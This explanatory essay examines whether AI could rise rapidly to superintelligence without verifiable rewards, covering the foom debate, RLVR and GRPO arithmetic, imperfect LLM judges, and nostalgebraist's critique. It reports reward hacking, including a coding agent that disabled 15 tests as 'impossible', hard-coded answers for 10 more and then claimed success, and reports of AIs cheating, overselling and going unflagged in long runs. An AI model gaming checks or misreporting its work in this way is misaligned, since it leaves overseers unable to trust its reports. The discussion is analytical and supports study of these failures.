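# Can AI rise rapidly to superintelligence without verifiable rewards? The feedback argument and nostalgebraist's critique

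## Foom, superintelligence and training on checkable answers

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, now gain much of their skill by practising on problems whose answers a computer can check. In mathematics, a program compares the model's final answer with a known one, and in programming, it runs the model's code against a set of tests. Most human work, such as writing a business plan or developing a theory of history, cannot be checked automatically. One argument holds that AI could not advance quickly and mostly on its own from roughly human ability to something far beyond it, because in such work it would stall near the level of the best human practitioners.

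### Foom and superintelligence

"Foom" imitates the sound of an explosion. Discussions of it usually refer to a debate that the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky held on a blog in late 2008, later republished as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). On 1 December Yudkowsky predicted a "fast, local increase in capability". Fast meant "weeks or hours rather than years or decades", and local meant that a single AI project would pull away from the rest of the world. The resulting system would be far smarter than anything else around and could quickly make advances that would take humans decades. Ten days later Yudkowsky allowed that his argument would still hold if the rise took two years. *Foom & Doom 1* (Byrnes, 2025) says the classic scenario takes days, weeks or maybe months, on very little computing power, and that timescale is roughly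 what most people mean by the word.

Superintelligence is a level of ability, and foom is a fast rise to it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined it as an intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in "virtually all domains of interest", so a program that beats every human only at chess doesn't qualify. Superintelligence could also arrive slowly. *AI Takeoff*, an entry on the LessWrong forum's wiki, describes a "soft takeoff" over years or decades, and one reason it gives for the slow pace is that the AI may depend on real-world feedback that has to play out in real time.

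Foom is supposed to happen through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which then build better ones still. The statistician I. J. Good set out the idea in 1965. Good argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that surpassed people at all intellectual activities would also design better machines, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Yudkowsky's *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) takes Good's passage as a starting point.

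In the 2008 debate Yudkowsky used a bond to show what the loop adds. An investor who spends the interest collects the same sum m every year, so the total grows linearly, as y = mt. An investor who buys more bonds with the interest earns in proportion to the total so far, so dy/dt = my and the total compounds, as y = e^(mt). Yudkowsky argued that human history looks more like the first case than people suppose, because humans reinvested the gains from farming and science in many things but never in larger or faster brains. He thought an AI could reinvest its gains in the equivalent of a larger or faster brain.

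Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could solve equations like these for a real self-improving AI, and drew only a qualitative conclusion. In his 2008 post *Hard Takeoff*, he argued that a process that feeds back into itself should either peter out or go foom, since a gentle middle course would need diminishing returns of exactly the right strength. A commenter called this a false dichotomy because m can take any value, and is right about the equation. If m is 0.02 a year, capability doubles every 35 years, and if m is 50 a year, it doubles every five days. Both are compound growth but only the second is a foom, so the argument for foom depends on an estimate of m.

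By 2013 Yudkowsky had reframed the question using k, which in nuclear physics is the number of further neutrons that each neutron sets off. If each improvement to an AI leads on average to less than one further improvement of the same size, the process fizzles. If k is slightly above one, growth speeds up over years, much as economies grow. If k is well above one and each round is short, the result is an explosion. Hanson had doubted that the feedback loop could be so strong. He estimated that an AI going from unimportant to able to take over the world would have to increase its total capacity to do things by some twenty orders of magnitude, far more than growth economists or most AI researchers would expect in a week. Yudkowsky answered that the project might first spend years reaching the critical point, and that two to six orders of magnitude would then be enough to reach advanced nanotechnology.

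The phrase has since acquired a more practical meaning. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system, given enough computing power, "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". Anthropic says it has not reached that point and that getting there is not inevitable.

The 2008 picture was of a program that rewrites its own source code. A language model has little source code, and its abilities are stored in billions of numbers, called weights, that are set during training. One reader of *hard takeoff* guessed at the time that the code of a working AI would be small and already well optimised, while the mind itself would be a vast mass of learned coefficients. Such a system would improve itself largely through better training, which requires something to learn from.

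### Three stages of training

Training starts with pretraining, in which the model goes through a very large body of mostly human text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word) at each point. The training procedure then adjusts the weights to make the token that came next more probable. Over trillions of tokens, the model becomes a very good imitator of the text and learns grammar, facts, styles of argument and a good deal of reasoning from it. Developers usually follow pretraining with supervised fine-tuning, a shorter round of training in which the model learns to imitate example answers.

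The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the model gets a score for its own output instead of an example to copy. The older form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. People compare pairs of responses and mark the one they like better. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict those preferences, and the main model is trained to get high scores from it. In August 2024 the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy described the reward model as "just a vibe check", in a passage that the programmer Simon Willison reproduced. He objected that it measures what looks good to human raters, which is only a stand-in for solving the problem. A model trained against it for long learns to exploit its quirks. Getting a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure is called reward hacking, and it limits how far developers can push RLHF.

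Karpathy contrasted this with board games, where winning is a real and unambiguous reward, and said nobody had yet convincingly shown the equivalent for language models in an open domain at scale. Developers made progress in narrower domains by using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), in which a program called a verifier scores each result by deciding whether it is right. According to Raschka's *The State Of LLMs 2025*, the paper on R1, a reasoning model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, presented RLVR together with an algorithm called GRPO. DeepSeek put the computing cost of turning its existing V3 model into R1 at only $294,000, excluding salaries and earlier experiments.

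In a December 2025 review of the year, excerpted by Willison (2025), Karpathy called RLVR the "de facto new major stage" of training. Models trained this way began, without prompting, to break problems into intermediate calculations and go back over their work, which looks like reasoning to a human reader. Karpathy wrote that RLVR gave so much capability for the money that it took over computing power originally meant for pretraining. He attributed most of that year's progress to longer reinforcement runs on models of about the same size. Models that have been through a great deal of RLVR are still trained with large amounts of RLHF, according to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*.

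### One step of RLVR

Suppose the model is given a competition problem whose answer is known to be 204. It writes 16 solutions, which differ because the model picks each token partly at random. The verifier checks only the last line, not the reasoning, and gives 1 for 204 and 0 for anything else. Say 4 answers are right and 12 are wrong.

GRPO turns these raw scores into "advantages" by comparing each attempt with its own group:

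advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

The mean reward is 4/16 = 0.25, and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) ≈ 0.433. Each correct attempt gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ +1.73, and each wrong one gets (0 − 0.25)/0.433 ≈ −0.58. The algorithm then adjusts the weights to make the tokens of the correct attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable, in proportion to these advantages. The positive and negative advantages balance, since 4 × 1.73 and 12 × 0.58 both come to about 6.9. Training then continues with another problem.

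Every token in an attempt receives the same advantage, so the algorithm does not distinguish the clever line in a solution from the padding around it. A lucky guess at the end of a muddled argument gets the same reward as a proof. Training still works because, over many thousands of problems, sound methods reach the right answer more often than muddled ones, and the small updates add up in their favour.

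Comparing attempts within the group also makes rare successes count for more. If only one attempt in 16 is right, its advantage is about +3.87, while each failure's is about −0.26. But if all 16 fail or all 16 succeed, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the problem, however much computing power the attempts used.

Information theory puts a limit on what a pass/fail result can convey. If an attempt succeeds with probability p, its result carries on average

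H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

bits, where one bit is the answer to an evenly balanced yes-or-no question. The maximum is 1 bit, at p = 50%. At p = 1% the average is about 0.08 bits. A success would then be quite informative, at 6.6 bits, but it comes once in a hundred attempts, and the other ninety-nine results only confirm what anyone would have guessed.

| Chance that one attempt succeeds | Average information per result | Chance that all 16 attempts fail |
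|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 bit | 0.002% |
| 25% | 0.81 bits | 1% |
| 10% | 0.47 bits | 19% |
| 1% | 0.08 bits | 85% |
| 0.1% | 0.01 bits | 98% |

An RLVR attempt may run to thousands of tokens and still return at most one bit, whereas pretraining supplies a correct answer at every token. This limits the amount of information, but a single bit can be valuable if it settles which of two whole strategies works. RLVR is a poor way to start from nothing because it needs a model that already succeeds occasionally. A commenter on nostalgebraist's essay *models may behave differently in graded episodes a tirade* (2026) pointed out that this initial ability comes from pretraining and fine-tuning, and so mostly from human work.

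### Three kinds of task

How far this method can go depends on where the score comes from. Some tasks can be checked exactly, quickly and cheaply, such as mathematics problems with known answers, proofs in a formal language, and programs that must pass tests. Parts of AI research can be checked this way too. With each new model, Anthropic gives Claude code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Grading the result only requires timing the code and running the checks. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled human researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold.

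Even an exact check covers only what its author thought to include. Another commenter on nostalgebraist's essay described leaving a coding agent to work until a few hundred tests passed. When the commenter returned hours later, the agent had reported success, but it had disabled 15 of the tests as "impossible" and written the expected answers directly into the program for 10 others.

Other tasks have a right answer that is slow or expensive to check. Finding out whether a drug helps patients takes a clinical trial, and testing some physics hypotheses takes a particle collider. RLVR could in principle train on such tasks, but doing so would be hard in practice. A group of 16 attempts at a two-year project means 16 two-year projects, and if the odds of success are low, all 16 will most likely fail and the model will learn nothing from them.

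People judge other kinds of work by taste or opinion. Karpathy's 2024 examples, in the passage Willison reproduced, were summarising an article and telling a joke. Philosophical argument and most prose are similar. More time or money would not produce an answer key, because competent judges disagree. To get a score, a developer has to ask people or use an LLM judge, a language model that marks another model's output. Ryan Greenblatt, in Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), reports that AI systems "seem to barely try at all" on conceptual and writing tasks where programmatic checks do not help. This is one heavy user's impression, not a measurement, but it is consistent with models making an effort where it raises their score.

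Real jobs mix all three. Checking whether software passes its tests takes seconds, but finding out whether other engineers can still maintain it in two years means waiting two years, and whether it is pleasant to use is partly a matter of opinion.

Much of the argument over what this implies for foom involves nostalgebraist, a pseudonymous writer of fiction and of essays on language models who posts on the forum LessWrong. Nostalgebraist has argued both that skills spread well beyond the tasks that developers score and that the quality of the graders limits what models learn. Nostalgebraist explains under the essay on graded episodes that "RLVR" there means all training that scores outcomes, whether or not the scorer is a verifier in the strict sense, and concedes that this usage may be a personal invention. So when nostalgebraist credits RLVR with making a model better at software design,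 that training may well include the verdicts of LLM judges.

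## The argument that unverifiable tasks stop AI at the level of the best humans

The case against foom that rests on missing verifiers has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A model trained to imitate human text produces work of about human quality.
2. To get beyond that, training needs a signal that correctly ranks better-than-human work above human work.
3. Only verifiers give such a signal.
4. Most of the skills that matter have no verifier.
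5. So in those skills AI stops near top-human level, the performance of the best human practitioners, and it cannot foom.

Ruthenis set out a full version of this argument in 2026 in *Thane Ruthenis's Shortform*, a thread of short posts on LessWrong. Ruthenis sorts AI progress into four sources and asks whether any of them could accelerate beyond the pace humans set. Larger models are better at nearly everything, including skills nobody can score, but developers cannot scale them up much faster. Better algorithms, in Ruthenis's view, have contributed little. Better data mostly means paying skilled people to write worked examples, so it grows only as fast as they can write them. The fourth source, RLVR, can advance rapidly, but only where checking is easy. Ruthenis therefore expects superhuman hacking, superhuman but "workmanlike" mathematics, and very fast AI research of the kind people already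 do. A laboratory could also hire scientists and train a model on their research taste, but Ruthenis thinks the model would get no better than the best of them.

The conclusion also needs two assumptions that the list leaves out. The first is that skill gained on checkable tasks does not carry over to uncheckable ones, which Ruthenis asserts and nostalgebraist disputes. The second is that a rapid rise to superintelligence depends on skill at the uncheckable tasks.

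### What imitation can teach

The premise about imitation is older than RLVR. An essay posted on LessWrong when GPT-4 was still a leading model worked it out in detail. According to the essay, a larger model imitates its training text more accurately. With enough capacity, it could portray an average person better than any novelist or actor could, and that person would still be average. The network's size limits how clever a character it can imitate, but nothing in pretraining pushes it towards a character cleverer than anyone who wrote the training text.

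The essay's author allowed that AI might go somewhat above the human level. Groups of people argue over and revise Wikipedia articles and scientific papers for weeks, and a large enough model might learn to write text of that quality in one pass. It might also extrapolate from how writing changes between an IQ of 80 and one of 160, up to a limit that the author put, generously, at about 240. Fewer mistakes and a larger vocabulary are easy to project, but it is much harder to project solutions to problems that no weaker writer ever solved, or the culture that a society of smarter minds would build over generations.

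Past that point the model would need new text, and only the cleverer model could write it. The author estimated the cost from the Chinchilla scaling laws, an empirical finding that training text should grow in proportion to model size if a developer wants the best result from a given amount of calculation. Suppose a mind k times as capable needs a model k times as large. It then needs k times as much text, and each word costs k times as much to generate:

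cost of the new training text ∝ k × k = k²

People supplied today's internet almost for free. Going from an IQ of 100 to 240 makes k equal to 2.4, so it would cost about 5.8 times as much as generating that internet with a model at the level of its writers.

If computing power also grows k-fold with each generation of AI, each generation takes k²/k = k times as long as the one before. With k = 2 and a first generation lasting one year, the next three take two, four and eight years. Capability and the time per generation both double, so capability grows linearly over time, as in Yudkowsky's example of the investor who spends the interest.

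Much of this depends on the numbers chosen. The author admitted picking k-fold growth in computing power because it gave an interesting result. If more capable AIs improved chips exponentially, a factor of k² would barely slow them until the hardware neared physical limits. The unit of intelligence is also doubtful, because IQ ranks people against one another and doesn't define "2.4 times as intelligent". The author stipulated that it means doing 2.4 times the calculation.

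One commenter disputed the premise, arguing that text records more than what its writers know. A paper in experimental physics contains measurements produced by the apparatus rather than the physicist. A model that predicted them well would have to know more physics than the author did before running the experiment. Predicting next year's social media posts would likewise take a better grasp of politics and economics than anyone has. I think this reply is right about knowledge, because pretraining can reward a model for knowing things that the people who wrote its training text did not.

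But the premise is about the model's output. If it is asked to continue a physicist's paper, the model will write what a physicist would probably have written, including the mistakes. Getting the better answer out of it takes further training, which needs a signal.

Other commenters questioned whether AI will keep needing so much data. They argued that people learn from far less text than language models do, so a more efficient learner is possible, and AI researchers working at machine speed might find one soon. The k² estimate would then need new inputs. The author answered that people start with much inborn structure and also learn from years of sight and touch, whereas a language model learns by the same procedure however clever the characters it imitates.

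In a later postscript, the author made an exception for mathematics, physical tasks in simulation and perhaps coding, where fast, reliable feedback might take performance far beyond the human level, but doubted that enough other fields would follow. In *The promise of reasoning models*, Epoch AI similarly argues that reinforcement learning, which had already worked in Go and the video game StarCraft II, has much more potential for superhuman performance than pretraining on text that people wrote.

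### Judges in place of verifiers

When a task has no verifier, developers can train a model on a judge's scores instead. After DeepSeek released R1, Caleb Biddulph argued on LessWrong that people were overlooking this option. A reward model can score a business plan or a short story, and reinforcement learning can then strengthen whatever reasoning led to the higher score. DeepSeek had already done this in R1's second stage of reinforcement learning, which used rule-based rewards for mathematics, code and logic, and scores from reward models for more general requests.

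A commenter replied that this would train the model to produce work that looks better to the judge. At first the work would also be better, but under strong optimisation it would come to look better without being better, because finding something the judge overrates is often easier than improving the work. The model would then train itself into "idiosyncratic uselessness". The commenter compared this to trying to become a master tactician or martial artist by imagining fights. If a mind's own judgments were a good enough signal, anyone could improve that way without limit.

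Biddulph thought writing was a closer comparison than fighting. Someone who has written little fiction can still tell good fiction from bad, and would probably write much better after a year's practice, even without showing anyone a page. Beginners are used to reading, but a fight puts their bodies in positions they cannot assess. Biddulph also proposed updating the reward model as the main model changes, and letting it reason before scoring.

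Judging work is much easier than producing it in some cases and harder in others. A program can check in seconds a formal proof that took years to find, and a gymnastics judge can score a routine without being able to perform it. But a programmer can take a minute to write a subtle security hole that a reviewer misses for years, and a long argument can hide a flaw that took no skill to introduce. A judge's average accuracy also poorly predicts how reliable it will be in training. A judge might be right about 95 out of 100 ordinary stories but wrong about nearly every story that a model has optimized, over millions of attempts, to get a high score from it.

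Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research describes something like this outside training. When one AI cheats on a long, difficult task, another AI that continues the project often fails to flag the cheating. Greenblatt suspects this is partly because the first AI's write-up misled the second.

### Where an imperfect judge leads

People who doubt that judges can replace verifiers draw at least three conclusions from it, often without separating them.

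The strongest version of this claim is that AI stops at the level of the best human *producer*. That would follow if a model could only copy examples, since the best people produced the best examples available. But if the model makes its own attempts and someone scores them, one of those attempts may be better than anything in the training text.

A weaker conclusion is that AI stops at the level of the best human *judge*, which is the highest quality at which the judge can still rank work correctly. That level may be well above what any person can produce, and a panel with plenty of time may be able to rank better work than a single reader could. In *A Bear Case*, Ruthenis (2025) expected something like this from training on AI feedback, with an improvement of fixed size and no self-improvement loop in the "soft" domains.

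The weakest conclusion is that progress slows but has no ceiling. If the judge makes random errors but is still right more often than wrong, the model needs more attempts to make the same gain.

Some arithmetic helps to tell these apart. Suppose a model writes 100 essays on a question, and their true quality follows a bell curve. On average the best of the 100 lies about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, where a standard deviation is the usual measure of spread. A perfect judge would pick that essay. Now take a judge whose scores have a correlation of 0.5 with true quality. Shown two of the essays at random, this judge prefers the better one two times in three. The essay with the top score still stands 2.5 standard deviations above the average *score*, but its expected *quality* is only

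0.5 × 2.5 ≈ 1.25

standard deviations above the mean. Half of the possible gain gets through.

Suppose the best human essayist's work is 2 standard deviations above the model's average. The model needs fewer than 30 attempts to match that if a perfect judge picks its best essay, and roughly 20,000 if the imperfect judge does. The judge's errors greatly increase the number of attempts needed, but they don't cap the model at the best writer's level.

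Training can also repeat the process. If the model learned to write at the level of the chosen essay, its average would rise by 1.25, and the next 100 attempts would start from there. A second round would raise the average to 2.5, past the best human, if the essays still varied as much and the judge remained as accurate. But if the judge couldn't distinguish between essays above a certain quality, its correlation with quality would fall to zero there and progress would stop.

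Reward hacking is worse than either. In the example, the winning essay is 1.25 standard deviations above average in quality, but about 2.2 above average in the part of the score unrelated to quality. If that part is pure chance, the model cannot learn it, so it does no lasting harm. But if it comes from a bias in the judge, such as a preference for a confident tone, the model learns both tone and quality, and more of the former.

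A single serious blind spot can erase all the gains. Suppose one essay in 1,000 contains a trick that always gets the top score, and essays with the trick are of average quality. The table gives the expected quality of the chosen essay, in standard deviations above the mean.

| Attempts | Perfect judge | Judge with correlation 0.5 | Same judge with the blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
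| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.13 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | 0.60 |
| 10,000 | 3.85 | 1.93 | 0.00 |

With 100 attempts, the trick turns up in about one batch in ten and does little harm. With 10,000, it is almost certain to turn up, and the judge picks it. A developer who tested this judge on small batches would find it useful and might not expect the collapse. Karpathy's warning that developers cannot run RLHF for too long, quoted in Willison (2024), fits the last column.

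A correlation of 0.5 may be too high for matters of taste. *Beyond Correctness* (2025), from ByteDance's Seed team and the research group M-A-P, tested judges on pairs of creative texts matched for correctness and length. Standard reward models agreed with people's preferences only 52.7% of the time. Under the same bell-curve assumptions, that implies a correlation of about 0.08, and the judge's pick from 100 texts would be about 0.2 standard deviations above average. However, matched pairs are harder to judge than random ones, and other kinds of judge do better.

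### Which premises carry the conclusion

The premise that training needs a signal to go beyond human work is almost a logical truth, because training cannot favour better work if the scores carry no information about quality. But the premise also requires the signal to rank work *correctly*, which is more than is needed. A signal somewhat better than chance is enough, as long as the model does not learn to exploit the signal's errors.

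The other premises are empirical. The premise about imitation matters less now that developers follow pretraining with so much reinforcement learning. The premise that most skills lack a verifier holds for most jobs, if a verifier has to be an exact check that is easy to run. But foom depends on whether the skills needed to improve AI have verifiers, and some of them do. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, argues from fast progress in verifiable domains that AI will match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and possibly within months. Lambert (2026), in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, agrees that models will be superhuman engineers of large computing clusters in a few years, but expects this to make experiments much easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature".

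Ruthenis, much like Lambert, argues that an AI trained to do what AI researchers do now will improve models in the ways people already do, only faster. If current methods lead to a ceiling, automating the research will just mean reaching it sooner. One commenter replied that no single large insight may be necessary. Many small improvements, each less important than the transformer (the network design behind today's language models), might together produce a system better than people at everything.

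The argument depends mostly on the premise that only verifiers give a usable signal. As stated, this is false, since the judge with a correlation of 0.5 gives one. A more defensible version is that only verifiers stay reliable when a model optimises hard against them. Even that is a matter of degree, because the coding agent that disabled 15 tests was exploiting a verifier. Another reply to Ruthenis was that a grader can itself call a language model, so the range of trainable tasks should widen as judges improve. According to a comment on *Models may behave differently in graded episodes*, it already seems to be standard practice for models to grade against model-written rubrics. Experiments are needed to show whether such judges stay reliable under heavy training.

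The argument depends just as much on the assumption that skills do not transfer between fields. If training on code and mathematics also improves judgement about business or history, a model can surpass the best people in those fields without any grader for them. Ruthenis says the argument would fail if RLVR led models to new concepts in mathematics, and not only to long constructions from known parts. Models might then invent a successor to deep learning, and the limits of present training would no longer apply. Ruthenis judged the AI results available at the time, including OpenAI's on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, to be constructions from known parts, but that judgement could change with new results.

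Even if AI could not exceed the best human at any unverifiable skill, one system could still be much more capable than any person, because it would have all those skills together. If talents were independent, only one person in 10³⁰ would be in the top thousandth for each of ten skills. Real talents tend to go together, but nobody is at once a leading surgeon, novelist, chip designer and negotiator. Combining what separate experts already know does not require a grader that can recognise superhuman work in any one field.

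Speed doesn't either. A system that works 50 times as fast as a person does a year's work in about a week, and its developer can run many copies at once. One commenter on the imitation essay thought AIs no cleverer than people could do decades of AI theory and chip design in a year. The essay's author accepted that such AIs would transform the world and doubted only that the acceleration would continue. Ruthenis is more sceptical and expects AI researchers and engineers of this kind to be little faster than humanity.

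Under the heading of superintelligence, Patel forecasts that AIs in 2030 will be "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". The ceiling argument allows for this, but it rules out superintelligence in Bostrom's sense, which means intelligence far above that of the best humans.

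## What nostalgebraist objects to

Nostalgebraist does not seem to have answered the ceiling argument in any single text. The critique comes from several pieces, most of them about something else. The main one, the 2026 essay on graded episodes (stretches of work that end in a score), is about why models that cheat ruthlessly in tests behave so much better in ordinary use. Nostalgebraist has added to it in comments on LessWrong. Two older pieces give background. *the void*, from June 2025, is about the character that a chatbot plays. *larger language models may disappoint you* (nost, 2021) is an unfinished draft, signed with a short form of the same name, which nostalgebraist already no longer fully endorsed when it was published.

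Nostalgebraist makes six points in these texts that bear on the ceiling argument, and some of them support it.

| Nostalgebraist's point | Premise or assumption it bears on | Effect on the ceiling argument |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained models combine traits that never occurred together in their training text | Imitation gives work of about human quality | Weakens it |
| Models became better at software design after more training on scored tasks | Skill does not carry over to uncheckable tasks | Weakens it |
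| A model's skill at recognising something can serve as a reward | Only verifiers give a usable signal | Weakens it |
| The graders' judgement limits what models learn | Only verifiers give a usable signal | Partly supports it |
| Coding agents know how to write maintainable code but don't do it | Most skills that matter have no verifier, and skill does not carry over | Supports it for now |
| The end point of a trend does not tell anyone when things will happen | The step from the premises to "no foom" | Weakens it, and weakens the case for foom too |

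### Combinations that nobody wrote

*LLMs May Find It Hard to FOOM*, the source of the k² estimate, treats a language model as a simulator of the people who wrote its training text. Anthropic's *The persona selection model* (2026) applies a similar idea to finished chatbots. In that account the model simulates a character, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the chatbot behaves. Anthropic lists nostalgebraist among the people who had the idea earlier.

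Nostalgebraist agrees that the assistant is a character, but denies that the model can only pick a character already in its training text. According to one of the LessWrong comments, models with only pretraining have been able, at least since GPT-3, to work out what something would be like if it were both an X and a Y, even when X and Y had almost certainly never appeared together. The first chatbots depended on this ability. Before they existed, nobody could have collected examples of a helpful AI with expert knowledge of nearly everything, and the closest thing in the training text was science fiction. With a suitable prompt, a pretrained model could still produce a recognisable, if unreliable, version of that character.

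In the comment, nostalgebraist also gives a reason why pretraining might teach more than copying. When a model reaches a new document, it predicts the text before the training procedure adjusts its weights. If no document appears twice, every adjustment favours whatever would have helped on text the model had never trained on, which is also the kind of text it processes after release. Nostalgebraist was unsure how strong this argument was. It depends on documents arriving one after another, and training on all of them at once might produce much the same model.

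The 2021 draft also argues that a model that gives a poor answer to a prompt may have been able to give a better one, because a good predictor copies the mistakes in its training text. Nostalgebraist compared a fair test to putting food at the end of a maze, which gives a mouse a reason to use whatever ability it has. Fine-tuning does something similar for a language model by giving it a direct signal about what the task is.

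The draft's main evidence came from the paper that introduced GPT-3. On most of the paper's tasks, GPT-3, working from examples in its prompt, did about as well as BERT-Large, a fine-tuned model 500 times smaller. Either prompting had failed to bring out much of GPT-3's ability or the extra size had added very little, and nostalgebraist wrote that nobody knew which. An addendum in November 2021 partly corrected this, because researchers had found a way to tune prompts by training that made GPT models competitive with BERT models of similar size.

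All this weakens the premise about imitation, but mostly by showing that models have broad knowledge. A character with the knowledge of a surgeon and a tax lawyer is more capable than either, but not necessarily better at surgery than the surgeon. Also, nostalgebraist does not credit pretraining with everything. In the same comment, nostalgebraist says that RLVR is at its best in long, multi-step planning and execution, which is very hard to get reliably from a model in any other way. Early attempts to build agents by prompting alone, such as AutoGPT, failed at this. A self-improving system would especially need this ability.

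### The software-design example

Nostalgebraist's most direct evidence against the ceiling argument is a personal observation in the essay on graded episodes. Nostalgebraist talks to OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol almost every day, often about software design, such as how to divide a program into parts and what information each part should have about the others. These questions have no answer key, and nostalgebraist asks them because the best design is unknown.

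Nostalgebraist writes that Sol is "really good" at these conversations and better than its predecessors, which were better than the models before them. As far as nostalgebraist has heard, the main difference between the generations is more RLVR on more varied tasks. Yet nostalgebraist also says that these conversations are impossible to verify, and that developers could not train on them directly even with a good grader. The improvement therefore presumably came from training on other tasks, which nostalgebraist calls "kind of crazy" and says would have seemed implausible in advance.

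One worry is that Sol has only become better at sounding right. Nostalgebraist answers that the software has users who never see the conversations and complain when they dislike a release, and that other programmers have to work with the code. This is better evidence than a good impression of the advice, but it doesn't show that Sol's advice is better than an older model's, since nobody built the same software with the older model. Nostalgebraist also reports that Sol is good at design, but not that it beats the best human designers.

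One commenter thought there was little to explain. If labs already have models grade work against rubrics written by other models, they have probably graded software design this way too. The commenter added that large, artificially generated coding tasks probably require better design anyway. Either way, developers may have been training design skill all along, even if they didn't intend to.

Nostalgebraist agreed that such grading happens, but said the essay uses "RLVR" broadly enough to include it. The reader replied that, if so, the essay was probably wrong to present the improvement as pure generalisation. Nostalgebraist did not answer this point. Under the broad definition, the sentence "more RLVR made models better at design" remains true, but it is no longer evidence against the ceiling argument, because it would be true even if a rubric had scored every design decision.

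Others proposed further routes. One commenter guessed that most of the helpful behaviour of coding agents comes from reinforcement learning with complex rubrics and realistic prompts, such as ones that start in the middle of a real coding session. Another suggested that after RLVR there may be a stage in which expert reviewers compare whole pieces of work, but later partly retracted this, saying that AI feedback would have been a better example. The commenter expected such comparisons to provide too little information to build up large bodies of superhuman knowledge, and to fail once the work was too advanced for the graders to assess.

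In a separate dispute about style, nostalgebraist had a better answer to the same kind of objection. DeepSeek's R1 has certain odd habits that V3 lacks, and the big difference between the two models is that R1 went through RLVR. LLM judges might also explain the habits, because DeepSeek used them at the end of R1's training. But DeepSeek stopped that phase after only 400 steps, when it noticed reward hacking, and models from several Western labs have the same habits. In nostalgebraist's experience, even a small change to a judge often leads a model to learn a quite different trick, so different companies' judges would be unlikely to produce the same habits.

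If that is right, training on mathematics and code changed how R1 writes prose, an unwelcome effect well outside the scored tasks. The argument is harder to apply to software design. Judges at different companies would have little reason to share a quirk, but they would all try to reward good design, so direct training would also produce similar improvements across companies.

The two explanations challenge different premises of the ceiling argument. If design skill came from training on other tasks, the assumption that skills do not transfer is wrong for at least one valuable skill. If it came from rubrics, judges can teach a skill that has no verifier, which casts doubt on the premise that only verifiers give a usable signal. The second result would weaken the argument less, because a model trained by judges may still stop improving once the judges can no longer recognize better work.

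The example also may not generalize far. Software design is very close to programming, so transfer between them is weak evidence of transfer to business or history. And nostalgebraist is present throughout, answering questions and rejecting bad ideas. One commenter suspected that the essay's contrast is really between short runs with frequent check-ins and long runs without them. Greenblatt's essay for Redwood Research is consistent with this. It reports that laziness and overselling tend to appear late in a long run, after roughly 500,000 to 700,000 tokens for Claude Opus 4.6. An AI that was improving itself would spend most of its time in long runs that nobody was checking.

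### How to tell transfer from direct training

Users cannot settle this by watching released models, because they don't know what the models were trained on. The same problem came up on LessWrong in a discussion of Claude's improvement at Pokémon. One person cited the improvement as an example of transfer, assuming that Anthropic had not trained Claude on the game. Another assumed that companies optimise for any benchmark people talk about, and would change their mind only if Anthropic explicitly denied doing so.

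A laboratory could run a fairly clean experiment to test the three explanations, since they predict different results. It would train several copies of one model on different mixes of tasks, using the same amount of computing power for each. Experienced engineers who had no part in writing the training rubrics would then compare the copies' designs without knowing which copy produced which.

| What the copy trains on | If skill transfers broadly | If large projects teach design | If rubrics teach design |
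|---|---|---|---|
| Short mathematics and coding problems with verifiers | Design improves | Little change | Little change |
| Large coding projects with verifiers | Design improves | Design improves | Little change |
| Short problems, plus design questions scored by rubric | Design improves | Little change | Design improves most |

Real results would probably be a mixture, so the useful quantity is a ratio:

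transfer = improvement on unscored tasks ÷ improvement on scored tasks

with both improvements in comparable units, such as standard deviations. Suppose the first copy gained one standard deviation on coding problems and 0.3 on design. Its transfer ratio would be 0.3, and the assumption that skills do not carry over would be false for design, though not by a wide margin.

An answer to the LessWrong question *Is there a ‘generalization barrier’ between easy-to-verify and hard-to-verify tasks* estimates that matching the effect of direct training would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many examples from a nearby field. It compares practising on more olympiad problems with practising on a looser question, such as which of two proofs is clearer. If 100,000 graded design questions would improve a model by some amount, 300,000 to a million coding problems might achieve the same without any design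 grader. That could be worthwhile, since a computer can check coding problems cheaply. The factor is a guess, not a measurement, and the answer notes that it would not stay constant, because returns diminish within a narrow field.

It would also help to measure qualities that no rubric mentions. A model that learned design from a rubric should improve most on the items listed, such as clear names and documented interfaces. If its designs also needed fewer repairs a year later, the rubric would be a less complete explanation of its improvement. Nostalgebraist's users and fellow contributors provide a little evidence of this kind, but only from one person's projects.

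### Recognition as a reward

Models are often better at recognising something than at producing it, and nostalgebraist argues that a developer can turn this recognition into a reward. In an example from the essay on graded episodes, current models can often tell from the prose alone that nostalgebraist is typing.

Suppose a developer wants a model to write like a particular author. Fine-tuning on the author's books teaches it to copy them token by token. Alternatively, the model could write new passages, and a second model could estimate how likely it is that the author wrote each one:

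reward = log P(author | passage)

If the recogniser gives one passage a 2% chance of being by the author and another a 20% chance, the rewards are about −3.9 and −1.6. Neither passage would fool anyone, so a pass/fail test would fail both and give GRPO no training signal. With the graded score, training can favour the second passage over the first. This requires no human raters, and the recogniser needs no extra training because it acquired its skill in pretraining.

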